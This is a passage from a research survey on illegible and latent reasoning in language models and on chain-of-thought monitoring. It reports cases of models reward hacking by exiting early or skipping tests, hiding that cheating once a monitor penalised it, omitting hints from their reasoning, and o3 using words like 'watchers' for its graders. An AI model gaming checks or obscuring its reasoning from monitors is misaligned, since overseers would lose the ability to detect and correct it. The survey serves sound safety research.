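On MATH-500, the fully trained symbol model used 11.6 times fewer tokens than the model that wrote out its steps, but scored 1.8 points lower. It scored slightly higher than that model on a test of following everyday instructions and on questions that require combining several facts, again with far fewer tokens.

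The saving was smaller on AIME, where the model used 3,438 tokens. It can write at most 128 symbols, so at least 3,300 of those tokens were ordinary text, and it probably did much of its reasoning in the reply rather than in the symbols. Ramji and colleagues also turned off the models' built-in thinking mode, so the comparison doesn't include the long reasoning that Qwen3 can normally write.

It is also unclear how much the symbols add on MATH-500. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B did slightly better with Deng and colleagues' gradual deletion method, which removes steps without replacing them, than with symbols. Two smaller models did about two points better with symbols. The deletion models did not receive the same reinforcement learning, which raised the symbol model's score by almost three points.

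Reinforcement learning without the warm-up barely changed accuracy. As with Coconut, the model needed written solutions to learn how to use its new medium.

### Whether the symbols form a language

Ramji and colleagues found that a few symbols became very common and most stayed rare. The frequencies roughly follow a power law, as word frequencies do in human languages. The researchers take this as a sign that the model reuses meaningful concepts. This is weak evidence, because random typing also produces a power law if you count the strings between spaces as words.

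Shuffling the symbols lowered the fully trained model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%, about the level of the model before any of this training. Cutting the sequence off after 32 symbols lowered it to 84.6%. So the order and the later symbols both matter, although some of the drop in accuracy may come from giving the model a sequence unlike those it trained on.

Each symbol is chosen from 64 and carries at most 6 bits, so a full sequence of 128 symbols carries at most 768 bits, about as much as 45 ordinary tokens at 17 bits each. The hidden states at those positions can hold much more, and the model can use them when it writes its reply. Some of the benefit may therefore come from computing at extra positions, as with filler dots. Ramji and colleagues report that their main trends held for vocabularies of 1 to 512 symbols. With only one symbol, sequences can vary only in length,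 so any benefit must come mostly from the extra positions. Identical pause tokens, added with a simpler form of training, lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 78.6%, so extra positions don't help unless the model learns to use them.

### Mixing English and Chinese

The best-known departure from ordinary language is the mixture of English and Chinese in R1-Zero's reasoning, which nobody designed. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared models at different stages of training and found the most mixing after reinforcement learning with checkable answers, less in models with only pretraining, and the least in models tuned on examples and human preferences. Mixing is therefore already present after pretraining, and reinforcement learning seems to increase it.

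If mixing languages made reasoning much more efficient, preventing it should noticeably lower performance. DeepSeek tested this on a model with seven billion parameters. Without a reward for staying in one language, the model's language consistency steadily declined during training, and with the reward it stayed stable. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores. The loss was small, but the test covers only one fairly small model, and the reward controls which language the model uses, not how clearly it writes.

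According to *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), making models reason in Latin or Chinese script significantly improved their answers to questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The models probably did better because they had learned from much more text in English and Chinese, not because they had found a medium better than human language. Bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence, as Sullivan and Koller (2026) point out in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, so mixing languages may not be a departure from human language at all.

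### The vocabulary of o3

Much of the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o3 contained English words in places where they made little sense. One fragment reads "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, got limited access to the hidden reasoning of o3 and a smaller model for a joint study described in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025).

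One commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a LessWrong post about unreadable reasoning, said the study found "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often in o3's reasoning as in ordinary web text. The odd words were more common in answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than in the tests for deception, so the model probably did not use them mainly to hide something.

In March 2026, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post by Bronson Schoen of Apollo and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, examined an early version of o3, before any safety training. As reinforcement learning went on, the model used words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" more often, and increasingly to mean whoever might be grading or monitoring it. Because these are ordinary English words, the researchers noticed the change only through extensive manual review. The model also used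 "Redwood", the name of a safety research organisation, for many things related to deception, evaluation or alignment. Across five tests, it mentioned Redwood more often than OpenAI.

These shifts in meaning may have a different cause from the repeated nonsense. A commenter on the LessWrong post who had worked on the study wrote that strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" seemed to come largely from later safety training, which put direct pressure on the reasoning text. Before that stage, the model's reasoning already used words in new senses but contained far fewer of these repeated strings. If this is right, the finished o3 is a poor guide to the effects of rewarding correct answers alone.

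Schoen has probably read as much raw reasoning from leading models as anyone. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he says that the odd terms have several meanings, which never become fixed. His best guess is that the terms work like a person's notes to themselves. He bases this partly on Gekhman and colleagues' finding that written reasoning can help a model recall facts it has stored. If he is right, "vantage" might help o3 even if no one could write down a definition of it.

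### Measurements of other models

Arun Jose's 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, used an AI judge to score reasoning from several model families for meaningless text, with higher scores for less legible reasoning. Average scores quoted in the LessWrong discussion were 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1, 3.78 for QwQ-32B and about 3.3 for smaller models trained on R1's output. R1's developers had tried to make its reasoning more readable than R1-Zero's, but by this measure they made little progress. Others in the discussion found R1's reasoning almost always readable when they used the model themselves, and they disagreed about whether faults at the companies hosting the models had affected the scores.

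Jose also tested whether the illegible parts help, and Sullivan and Koller report that removing them made performance considerably worse. This is the best evidence that text can be useful to a model even when it looks like nonsense to people. It doesn't show how the text helps, because removing it takes away forward passes as well as whatever the words express.

The reasoning of newer OpenAI models has not clearly become easier to read. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of GPT-5's reasoning that includes the line "Ear illusions." Apollo found that in GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, 0.55% of reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. That is about 34 times the share, but still only about one token in 180. The figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. Apollo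 also reported that the foreign words often fit the meaning of the sentence and were more common when the reasoning had broken down into repetitive loops.

Another commenter argued that o3's reasoning is harder to read than that of any other developer's models, including several more capable ones. If so, strong reasoning doesn't require strange language. But outsiders generally don't know how much those developers trained their models to write readable reasoning.

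Legibility also depends on whether the reader can use the text. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models and gave progressively longer portions of them to two much weaker models. Scores were higher when the weaker models could then solve the problem more often. More accurate models tended to score somewhat lower, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked eleventh in legibility. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in legibility, so a strong model can write reasoning that weaker ones can follow. Low scores don't necessarily indicate odd vocabulary, since a chain in perfect English also scores badly if it leaves out steps that the weaker model needs.

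### Shorthand and length pressure

Developers often penalise long reasoning because it costs money. That could lead a model to develop a compact code, in which case drifting from ordinary language would make its reasoning more efficient. *The unintelligibility is ours* tests this idea on DeepSeek V3.2, whose training included a length penalty. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model's sentences became shorter as it went on. It dropped verbs and spaces and abbreviated the animals' names.

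The abbreviations didn't save tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" are each one token for the model, but "Dg" and "Fs" are each two. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out. The occasional Chinese phrases in this kind of reasoning also contain a mistake people make when they type Chinese phonetically, which is to choose a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. A model doesn't type, so it must have learned the mistake from human text.

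This suggests that the model imitates the hurried notes people write, whether or not they are efficient for a machine. Length pressure may still encourage this imitation, since leaving out a verb saves a token, and one passage from one model can't rule out real savings elsewhere. But length pressure doesn't explain o3's repetitions well, because writing "disclaim" twice uses more tokens than writing it once.

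### Leftovers that training never removed

Drift may also occur without serving any purpose. Outcome reinforcement learning reinforces every token of a successful attempt, so a harmless odd word can become more common by chance, and nothing in training discourages it.

Sullivan and Koller give a formal version of this argument. Let P be the way people would write reasoning z and an answer y to a question x, and let π be the way the model writes them. They define language drift as

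LD(π) = average over x of KL(P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x))

They prove that training on example solutions puts a finite limit on this drift, but rewarding only correct answers does not. Training on examples penalises a model for making human-like text too unlikely, while a reward for the answer does not depend on the text before it.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the best reward a model can reach, and conclude that keeping reasoning readable may require giving up some performance. That conclusion is too strong, because their measure of drift includes the answers as well as the reasoning. Suppose people choose between two answers and are right 60% of the time, and a model reasons in exactly the same words as they do. If the model is right 99% of the time, its drift is 1.2. At 99.9% its drift is 2.1, and it grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. Sullivan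 and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that if a right answer follows a human-like wrong solution, the words of the solution have changed their meaning. Their measure would also count it as drift if a model wrote correct solutions in plain English more often than people do.

Their experiments are more informative. They trained three small models on GSM8K, five times with reinforcement learning and five times on written solutions. Three other models then tried to guess the answer from parts of the reasoning, without seeing the question. The table gives each method's accuracy and the difference in how well the other models guessed. A negative number means reinforcement learning made the reasoning harder to follow.

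| Model | Reinforcement learning | Written solutions | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 79% | 63% | 0.02 |

Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after its answer. The other two models had to learn something new, and their language drifted. In one example, a Llama model confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of learning new kinds of reasoning. The results fit this explanation, but three models are too few to establish it. The readers may also have found the written solutions easier because they had seen similar ones in training.

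Both models that drifted were less accurate with reinforcement learning than with training on written solutions, so there is no sign that the new language worked better. Models from different training runs were also worse at following one another's reasoning after reinforcement learning. Accidental changes would probably have this effect, but useful codes could too, because two codes can differ completely and work equally well, as human languages do.

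### What grading the answer does to the reasoning

A grader that sees only the final output can still affect the reasoning, an effect researchers call spillover. The same parameters produce both, so training a model to avoid certain words in its answers may make it avoid them in its reasoning too. The answer also depends on the reasoning before it, so reinforcement learning favours whatever reasoning tends to come before a well-rated answer. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) lists a 2025 paper by Drori and colleagues among the studies in which pressure from a monitor made reasoning harder to monitor.

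Yan and Hewitt's own experiments test a different effect of grading only the output. They trained three open models with rewards that contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a maximum number of words, but only replies that exceeded it earned the reward. The models learned to write replies up to three times too long, while still mostly reasoning about how to stay within the limit. Across this and two other tasks, the models followed the faulty reward in 87% of cases on average. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of those cases.

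The reasoning in these cases is mostly legible but still doesn't reveal what the model is about to do. Yan and Hewitt suggest that models mainly discuss what is in the prompt. They therefore had a language model infer a description of the reward from attempts during training and added it to the prompt. Models trained this way often named the rewarded behaviour openly, and monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports another remedy, in which models are trained so that their reasoning contains more information about the output than the prompt alone provides.

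Spillover is an unlikely source of o3's odd words. Graders usually prefer clear, polite answers, so spillover should make reasoning read more like a finished answer. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion suspects that spillover explains the tidy English of Anthropic's models. It could also produce reasoning that reads well but leaves things out, and overseers might find those omissions harder to detect than an odd word.

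### Telling a code from noise

An unreadable passage could be a useful code, it could give the model extra forward passes, or it could do nothing. Researchers could tell these cases apart by changing the passage and letting the model continue:

| Change to the passage | If it is a useful code | If it only adds computation | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | No change |
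| Replace it with random words of the same length | Accuracy falls | No change | No change |
| Replace it with a plain-English translation | Accuracy holds, but with more tokens | No change if the length is similar | No change |

Jose's result, as Sullivan and Koller report it, corresponds to the first row, so it can't separate the first two cases. The third row matters most for efficiency, and it requires a translation. Without a stable dictionary, researchers would have to propose a meaning for each passage and check whether it predicts what the model does next on new problems. They would also need to make similar edits to readable passages for comparison, because any edit can confuse a model by giving it text it wouldn't have written.

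A better test would train the same model twice, with and without a penalty for unusual language, and compare accuracy at equal numbers of tokens. DeepSeek's experiment with the language reward comes closest, and in it accuracy fell little or not at all.

So far, reinforcement learning has made some models' reasoning less readable, but nobody has shown that it has given them a more efficient language. DeepSeek V3.2's shorthand saved no tokens in the passage tested, and the small models that drifted did worse than those trained on written solutions. Jose's finding leaves open the possibility that some strange text is useful. The clearest savings come from Abstract Chain-of-Thought, but engineers designed its symbols, and reinforcement learning couldn't make them useful until the model had learned how to use them from written solutions.

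## What overseers lose when reasoning is not written down

Odd vocabulary makes a chain of thought harder to read, but people can still study it. Latent reasoning leaves no text for the steps it replaces. How much overseers would lose depends on how much they can learn from the text now.

### Why hard tasks leave a written trace

The main argument for reading a model's reasoning comes from Korbak and colleagues, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. When a task needs more dependent steps than one forward pass allows, a standard transformer has to write some of them down. People can usually understand these written steps because the model learned to write from human text. A monitor, normally another language model, can read the reasoning and flag suspicious cases, which the developer can block or examine more closely.

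Korbak and colleagues think many of the gravest risks would require this kind of extended reasoning. A model that sabotaged its developer's work, or copied itself to an outside computer without anyone noticing, would probably have to plan over many steps. In the card task used by He and colleagues, small transformers could only guess once the experimenters erased their written results. A model should rely on its text in the same way when a plan has enough steps that depend on earlier ones.

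This holds only under four conditions. The network must have no other way to carry results back to its first layer, which rules out continuous thoughts and latent feedback. The tokens must keep roughly their ordinary meanings, and o3's vocabulary shows that these can shift. The harmful behaviour must need more serial reasoning than one pass allows, and some dangerous actions may need very little. The incriminating part of the reasoning must also appear in the text.

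The depth limit also allows a model to leave steps out of the written record. The four-layer model from He and colleagues could follow about 30 card instructions in one pass, so in principle it would need to write down only every thirtieth result. As models learn to do more in each pass, they need to write down fewer steps for a given task.

Models also write down many steps they could have done silently. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity to think out loud from the necessity of doing so. Monitoring that relies on the propensity can still catch misbehaviour, but harmless-looking text is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Training could change the propensity without making the model less capable.

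### Catching a model that cheated on its tests

Reinforcement learning on programming tasks often rewards a model when its code passes a set of tests. Sometimes a model can earn the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers looked for reward hacking while OpenAI was training a reasoning model related to o1 and o3-mini. The model had found two tricks that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the tests count as skipped. The researchers could find both with a simple text search of the code, so they knew when the model had used them.

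They asked GPT-4o, a weaker model, to look for cheating. One version of this monitor saw only the monitored model's actions and outputs, and another also saw its chain of thought. The table shows how much of the cheating each version flagged.

| What the monitor could read | Ending early | Skipping tests | Both tricks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% |

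With the reasoning, the monitor missed 5% of the cheating instead of 40%. Of its flags, 77% matched one of the two tricks, compared with 81% without the reasoning, so it didn't catch more cheating by flagging nearly everything. Some of the other flags may also have been correct, because the monitors looked for any kind of cheating.

These figures cover two simple tricks that people also noticed or would soon have noticed. Nobody has a full list of the cheating in that training run, so the detection rate for rarer tricks is unknown. Baker and colleagues do say they found few that the monitor had missed. Encouragingly, GPT-4o worked as a monitor despite being much weaker at programming than the model it monitored, probably because it could recognise a stated plan to cheat even when it couldn't judge the code itself.

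A second experiment used a less advanced model and a monitor that read only the chain of thought. At first, the researchers rewarded the model just for passing the tests. It learned to cheat by changing the tests, and halfway through training the monitor was flagging almost every case. The researchers then trained another model that earned the reward only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. This model cheated less and wrote more genuine solutions. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it, because the reasoning now read like ordinary work on the problem.

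Early in training, the penalty had only improved the model's behaviour. The researchers noticed when this changed because they had built tasks where they could detect cheating by other means, which is rarely possible in ordinary training. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) therefore recommends against putting strong pressure on the reasoning of leading models. If the raw reasoning is unsuitable for users, a separate model can summarise it. The experiment somewhat exaggerates the practical danger, since a monitor with access to the model's actions as well could have detected such obvious changes.

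Baker and colleagues say developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", meaning slightly weaker models or higher running costs, to keep reasoning useful for oversight. Avoiding latent reasoning could require a similar sacrifice, though for continuous thoughts it looks small so far.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

The main objection to monitoring is that written reasoning may omit what determined the answer. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated answer A, and another was a block of invented data about the question that included an answer. When a model had used the hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

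Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. For a more worrying group of hints, including a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. The chains that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average, so the models weren't leaving it out just to be brief.

Anthropic then trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and programming problems, expecting that a model that relied more on its written steps would also disclose its use of hints more often. Disclosure rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another test, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than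 2% of cases.

Researchers disagree about how much such results show. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can leave out a hint without being unfaithful, because a model's internal computation may not translate neatly into a step-by-step account. That is a fair point about explanation, but an overseer who needed to know about the hint still wouldn't learn of it from the written reasoning. Results also vary between models and methods. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, though that comparison used only one kind of hint.

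A more important limitation is that the questions were too easy to require written reasoning, as Anthropic acknowledges. A model can take in a hint like "the answer is A" in a single pass, so the depth argument gives no reason to expect the hint to appear in the text.

### Clues that take work to decode

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, published in August 2025, tested what happens when a clue is harder to use. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems with whole-number answers. It chose problems the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

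The researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To find out whether a model needed written reasoning to decode a clue, they asked it to answer immediately and estimated the probability it assigned to the right number. They counted the clue as requiring a chain of thought if this probability was 1% or less, and as trivial if it was 99% or more. The three kinds of clue they copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were trivial for every model they tried.

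METR examined 21,272 attempts with clues that required written reasoning. It found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of decoding it, and even those may have been labelling errors. A model can show its steps without being honest about them. In one invented example, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7. Its account of where the numbers came from is false, but a reader can follow the whole calculation.

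The researchers also gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked it to judge whether a model had used one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the attempts that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. Even with trivial clues, which models often failed to mention, it caught 99% of the attempts that used one. A chain of reasoning that reaches the answer to a very hard problem without a working solution is probably suspicious enough to reveal that the model used a clue.

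Baker and colleagues call reasoning faithful with respect to one property of the output, such as cheating, if it contains all the information relevant to predicting that property. The text can then leave out almost everything else about the computation. If the information is there but a particular monitor can't interpret it, the problem is legibility, and a better monitor could solve it.

METR's results depend on somewhat artificial conditions. The models tended to ignore the clues, so METR wrote an unusual prompt that made them rely on the clues. The prompt may also have made them discuss the clues more. The results held up under modest attempts to make models conceal what they were doing, but METR did not train any model against its detector, whereas OpenAI had trained a model against its monitor.

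False alarms would also matter more in practice. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 involves misbehaviour, and a monitor has the same accuracy as METR's detector. In 100,000 attempts, it would catch 99 of the 100 bad ones and flag about 3,800 harmless ones, so only one alarm in 39 would be real. The monitor could still be useful if alarms are easy to handle, for example because the model can try again.

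### Putting a number on unwritten reasoning

The depth argument depends on how many serial steps a model can take between readable tokens. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to count these steps. It treats the whole computation as a circuit whose gates take at most two inputs, and marks the points where the model produces something people can interpret. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through any of those points.

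Adding eight numbers with two-input gates takes three rounds, which leave four sums, then two, then one. Adding n numbers therefore takes about log₂ n rounds, however many gates work in parallel. The definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is generally impractical, so published figures are upper limits. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a limit of 4,490 for the version with one billion parameters and 11,662, only 2.6 times as high, for the version with 27 billion.

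Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published its own version in September 2026, with a more specific but fairly permissive rule for what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. A token breaks an opaque path only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text or code. The rule also requires that developers have not added new outputs without meanings people can understand, or changed the model to treat its tokens as a different kind of data. Developers can therefore estimate a model's opaque serial depth before training it.

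For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a context of S tokens, the approximation is

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The term with d comes from the large sums in each layer's matrix multiplications, and the term with S comes from attention, which adds up information from the whole context. The 17 covers the remaining work, including shorter sums inside attention. For a model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens, log₂ d is 13 and log₂ S is 17, so

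depth ≈ 60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160

The next table applies this figure to other ways of using the same network.

| Design | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning, of any length | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| All 60 layers run twice per token | 2 × 5,160 | 10,320 |
| 128 symbols with no prior meaning, as in Abstract Chain-of-Thought | 128 × 5,160 | About 660,000 |
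| 1,000 continuous thoughts | 1,000 × 5,160 | About 5.2 million |

A model that writes 10,000 ordinary tokens does far more computation than one that writes ten, but both have the same opaque depth because every token breaks the path. With 1,000 continuous thoughts, the path continues through all 1,000 passes. The full-bandwidth transformer would also reach an opaque depth of about 5.2 million after 1,000 tokens at this size, because its hidden state bypasses the tokens.

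These numbers aren't comparable with Arike's limit of 10,000 operations, because he counts a matrix multiplication as one operation, while here it takes about 13 steps. The two circuit definitions also give somewhat different depths, because Sheffield and colleagues let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow only certain operations.

Making an ordinary transformer larger increases its depth slowly. Doubling the width of the example model adds 240 to its depth, and extending its context to a million tokens adds 180. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with written reasoning whose depth exceeds 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. They consider even doubling the depth through loops equivalent to years of ordinary growth.

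Other designs have different limits. In a recurrent network, which passes a state directly from each token to the next, an opaque path can move up one layer or along one token at a time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the path's length therefore grows with the number of layers plus the number of tokens, not their product. If a model can store hidden states in a lasting memory and keep working on them in later conversations, the path's length has no fixed limit.

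### What the depth figure misses

Opaque serial depth measures how much unwritten reasoning a design permits, but a model may not use that capacity. Coconut's thoughts add to its depth, although removing them hardly changed its accuracy on ProsQA. Blended tokens count as opaque too, even though Wu and colleagues found that QwQ-32B mostly followed the most likely token in each blend.

The measure can also miss a loss of readable reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately count text as readable even if reinforcement learning has garbled it, because nobody can predict garbling from a model's design. Training a model to skip written steps, as Deng and colleagues did, also leaves its depth unchanged. The model has the same number of layers, but it does more of its reasoning within them and writes less for an overseer to read.

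A readable state may not show how the model reached it. Text diffusion models, for example, draft many tokens in parallel and revise them over several rounds. Each draft counts as readable, so the opaque depth is that of a single round. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a series of drafts may not lay out the reasoning the way a chain of thought often does.

They suggest two ways to judge whether a state is interpretable. One is to consider what training encouraged the model to put there. The other is to have people or monitors answer questions about the computation using only that state. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of this kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe three types, in which a monitor has to tell whether someone altered the prompt, which steps the model used, or whether the answer has a certain property.

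Some high depths may be false alarms. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model scores much higher per layer than most transformers because of a few long sequences of very small calculations. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition. Their figure also doesn't change when agents that already have very deep hidden computation start exchanging hidden states instead of text.

It is therefore still unclear how well depth predicts monitorability. Sheffield and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's *Loss of Oversight* (2026) for the view that some changes in architecture could greatly reduce monitorability. The issue became more pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI reported much lower monitorability for its GPT-6 Astra model. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested the effect of depth directly by running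 Ouro with four, six and eight loops. When the prompt discouraged the model from revealing what determined its answer, more loops made the reasoning less informative on three of the eight tasks and had little or no clear effect on the rest. Looped models in general were no less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth. The Ouro results are only a first indication because they come from small models running more loops than their default.

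Researchers can also measure what models can do without writing out their reasoning. METR, for example, tested whether a model could name a clue's answer immediately. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long a task frontier models can complete without a chain of thought, measured by the time the task takes people. Neither kind of test measures depth directly, because a better score could come from more layers, from better use of the same layers, or from already knowing the answer. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend tracking depth alongside such tests.

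### Debugging, scientific checking and accountability

Readable reasoning is useful even when nobody suspects misbehaviour. During OpenAI's training run, the monitor's alarms led engineers to bugs in the programming tasks, which they fixed while training continued. Korbak and colleagues add that reading the reasoning can show what a score alone would hide, such as when a model failed a test because of a broken tool or passed it because it had memorised the answer.

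If an agent's reasoning were latent, developers would still have a record of its actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes this record as covering the agent's commands, edits, test results and final product. The paper gives reasoning traces a narrower role and cautions against treating them as ground truth. For example, the record would show that an agent had edited the wrong file, while the reasoning might show that it had misread the request. Without the reasoning, a developer would have to find the misreading by running the agent again with altered instructions.

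Checking a scientific result depends less on whether the written reasoning reflects how the model found it. A mathematician only needs the proof to be valid, and a computer can check a formal proof like AlphaProof's without any information about the network that produced it. Overseers would therefore lose little if a model reasoned without language but wrote out a complete proof at the end. They would lose more when a conclusion is hard to test, such as a forecast or an estimate based on incomplete data. Readers then need to see the model's assumptions and the alternatives it rejected, and a short final answer may include neither.

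Accountability requires more, because a patient or a defendant may need to know what actually influenced a decision. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to make models interpretable. The share was 16 of 42 in medical AI and 17 of 27 in work on autonomous systems. The hint experiments show why that trust can be misplaced. In an example from Anthropic, a model is asked which of four things increases cancer risk and is given a hint pointing to fish, the wrong answer. The model writes a long argument for fish and never mentions the hint.

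A hospital that relied on this argument would have a record of the decision but not of its cause. Latent reasoning could make this problem worse. A model can still write an explanation after reasoning in hidden states, just as Claude said it carried the 1 when it had added 36 and 59 another way. But the answer would no longer depend on the written steps, so an auditor couldn't test the explanation by changing a step and checking whether the answer changed.

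## Reading reasoning from hidden states

If a model doesn't write out its reasoning steps, an auditor can still read and alter its hidden states. Researchers have practised this on steps that ordinary models don't write out.

### Finding an unwritten spider

Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer 8, it first has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

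The simplest way to look for the missing step is vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens. It takes the hidden state h from a middle layer and scores it as if it came from the last one:

softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Researchers can read an intermediate state by applying W_U, the matrix that normally turns the final state into token scores. If "spider" gets one of the highest scores, the state probably contains that concept. The method works well in late layers but less well in earlier ones, which represent information differently.

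A probe tests a hidden state for one concept that researchers have chosen, so it can't reveal concepts they didn't think to test for. To build a probe for "spider", researchers can average the hidden states from many other prompts that imply a spider, then subtract the average for prompts about animals in general. The result is a direction v. A large dot product v · h suggests that a new hidden state h contains the concept.

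To test whether the model uses the concept, researchers change the hidden state, for example by replacing "spider" with "ant", and check whether the answer changes from 8 to 6. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that this change occurred in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's paper introduces a more accurate form of vocabulary projection. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which here gives the change in each number of the final hidden state when someone slightly alters one number in an earlier state. The slopes depend on the text, so the researchers average them over a thousand prompts, and over the current position t and all later positions t′:

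J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

Each layer has its own J. If J left every vector unchanged, the method would be the ordinary logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, the lens lists words that the state makes the model more likely to write at some point, even if the model never writes them. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers of Claude Opus 4.5.

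The lens also gives each token a direction, so the researchers can swap one concept for another. If a state contains five units of "spider" and one of "ant", they exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the state unchanged. They tried this on 50 questions that involve an intermediate step the model doesn't write down. The answer that fits the new concept became the model's first choice in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

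Such a swap could change the answer only because the direction for "spider" also contained a little of "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

In another test, the same swap had to work for several questions, such as those about a country's capital, language and continent. It succeeded in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when the swap was made at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may do some of its arithmetic with small numbers in a form that the lens doesn't capture. That would be a serious gap, because most experiments with continuous thoughts use arithmetic.

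### What the model could not do without these concepts

Only about 25 of the lens's directions are active in a typical middle-layer state. The researchers call the space of combinations of so few directions the J-space. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the hidden states, but it seems to matter a lot for reasoning.

To find out how much, they removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a band of layers in Sonnet 4.5. They kept the directions for any word the model was about to write, so that the test would affect its reasoning more than its choice of words. With the widest band, accuracy on questions that required an unwritten step fell almost to zero. The model also became worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at translation, summarising, analogies and decoding a simple cipher. It did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment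 and finding answers in a passage.

On GSM8K, the model's accuracy held up much better when it wrote out its steps than when it answered immediately. Written steps can apparently replace some of the computation that otherwise takes place in the J-space.

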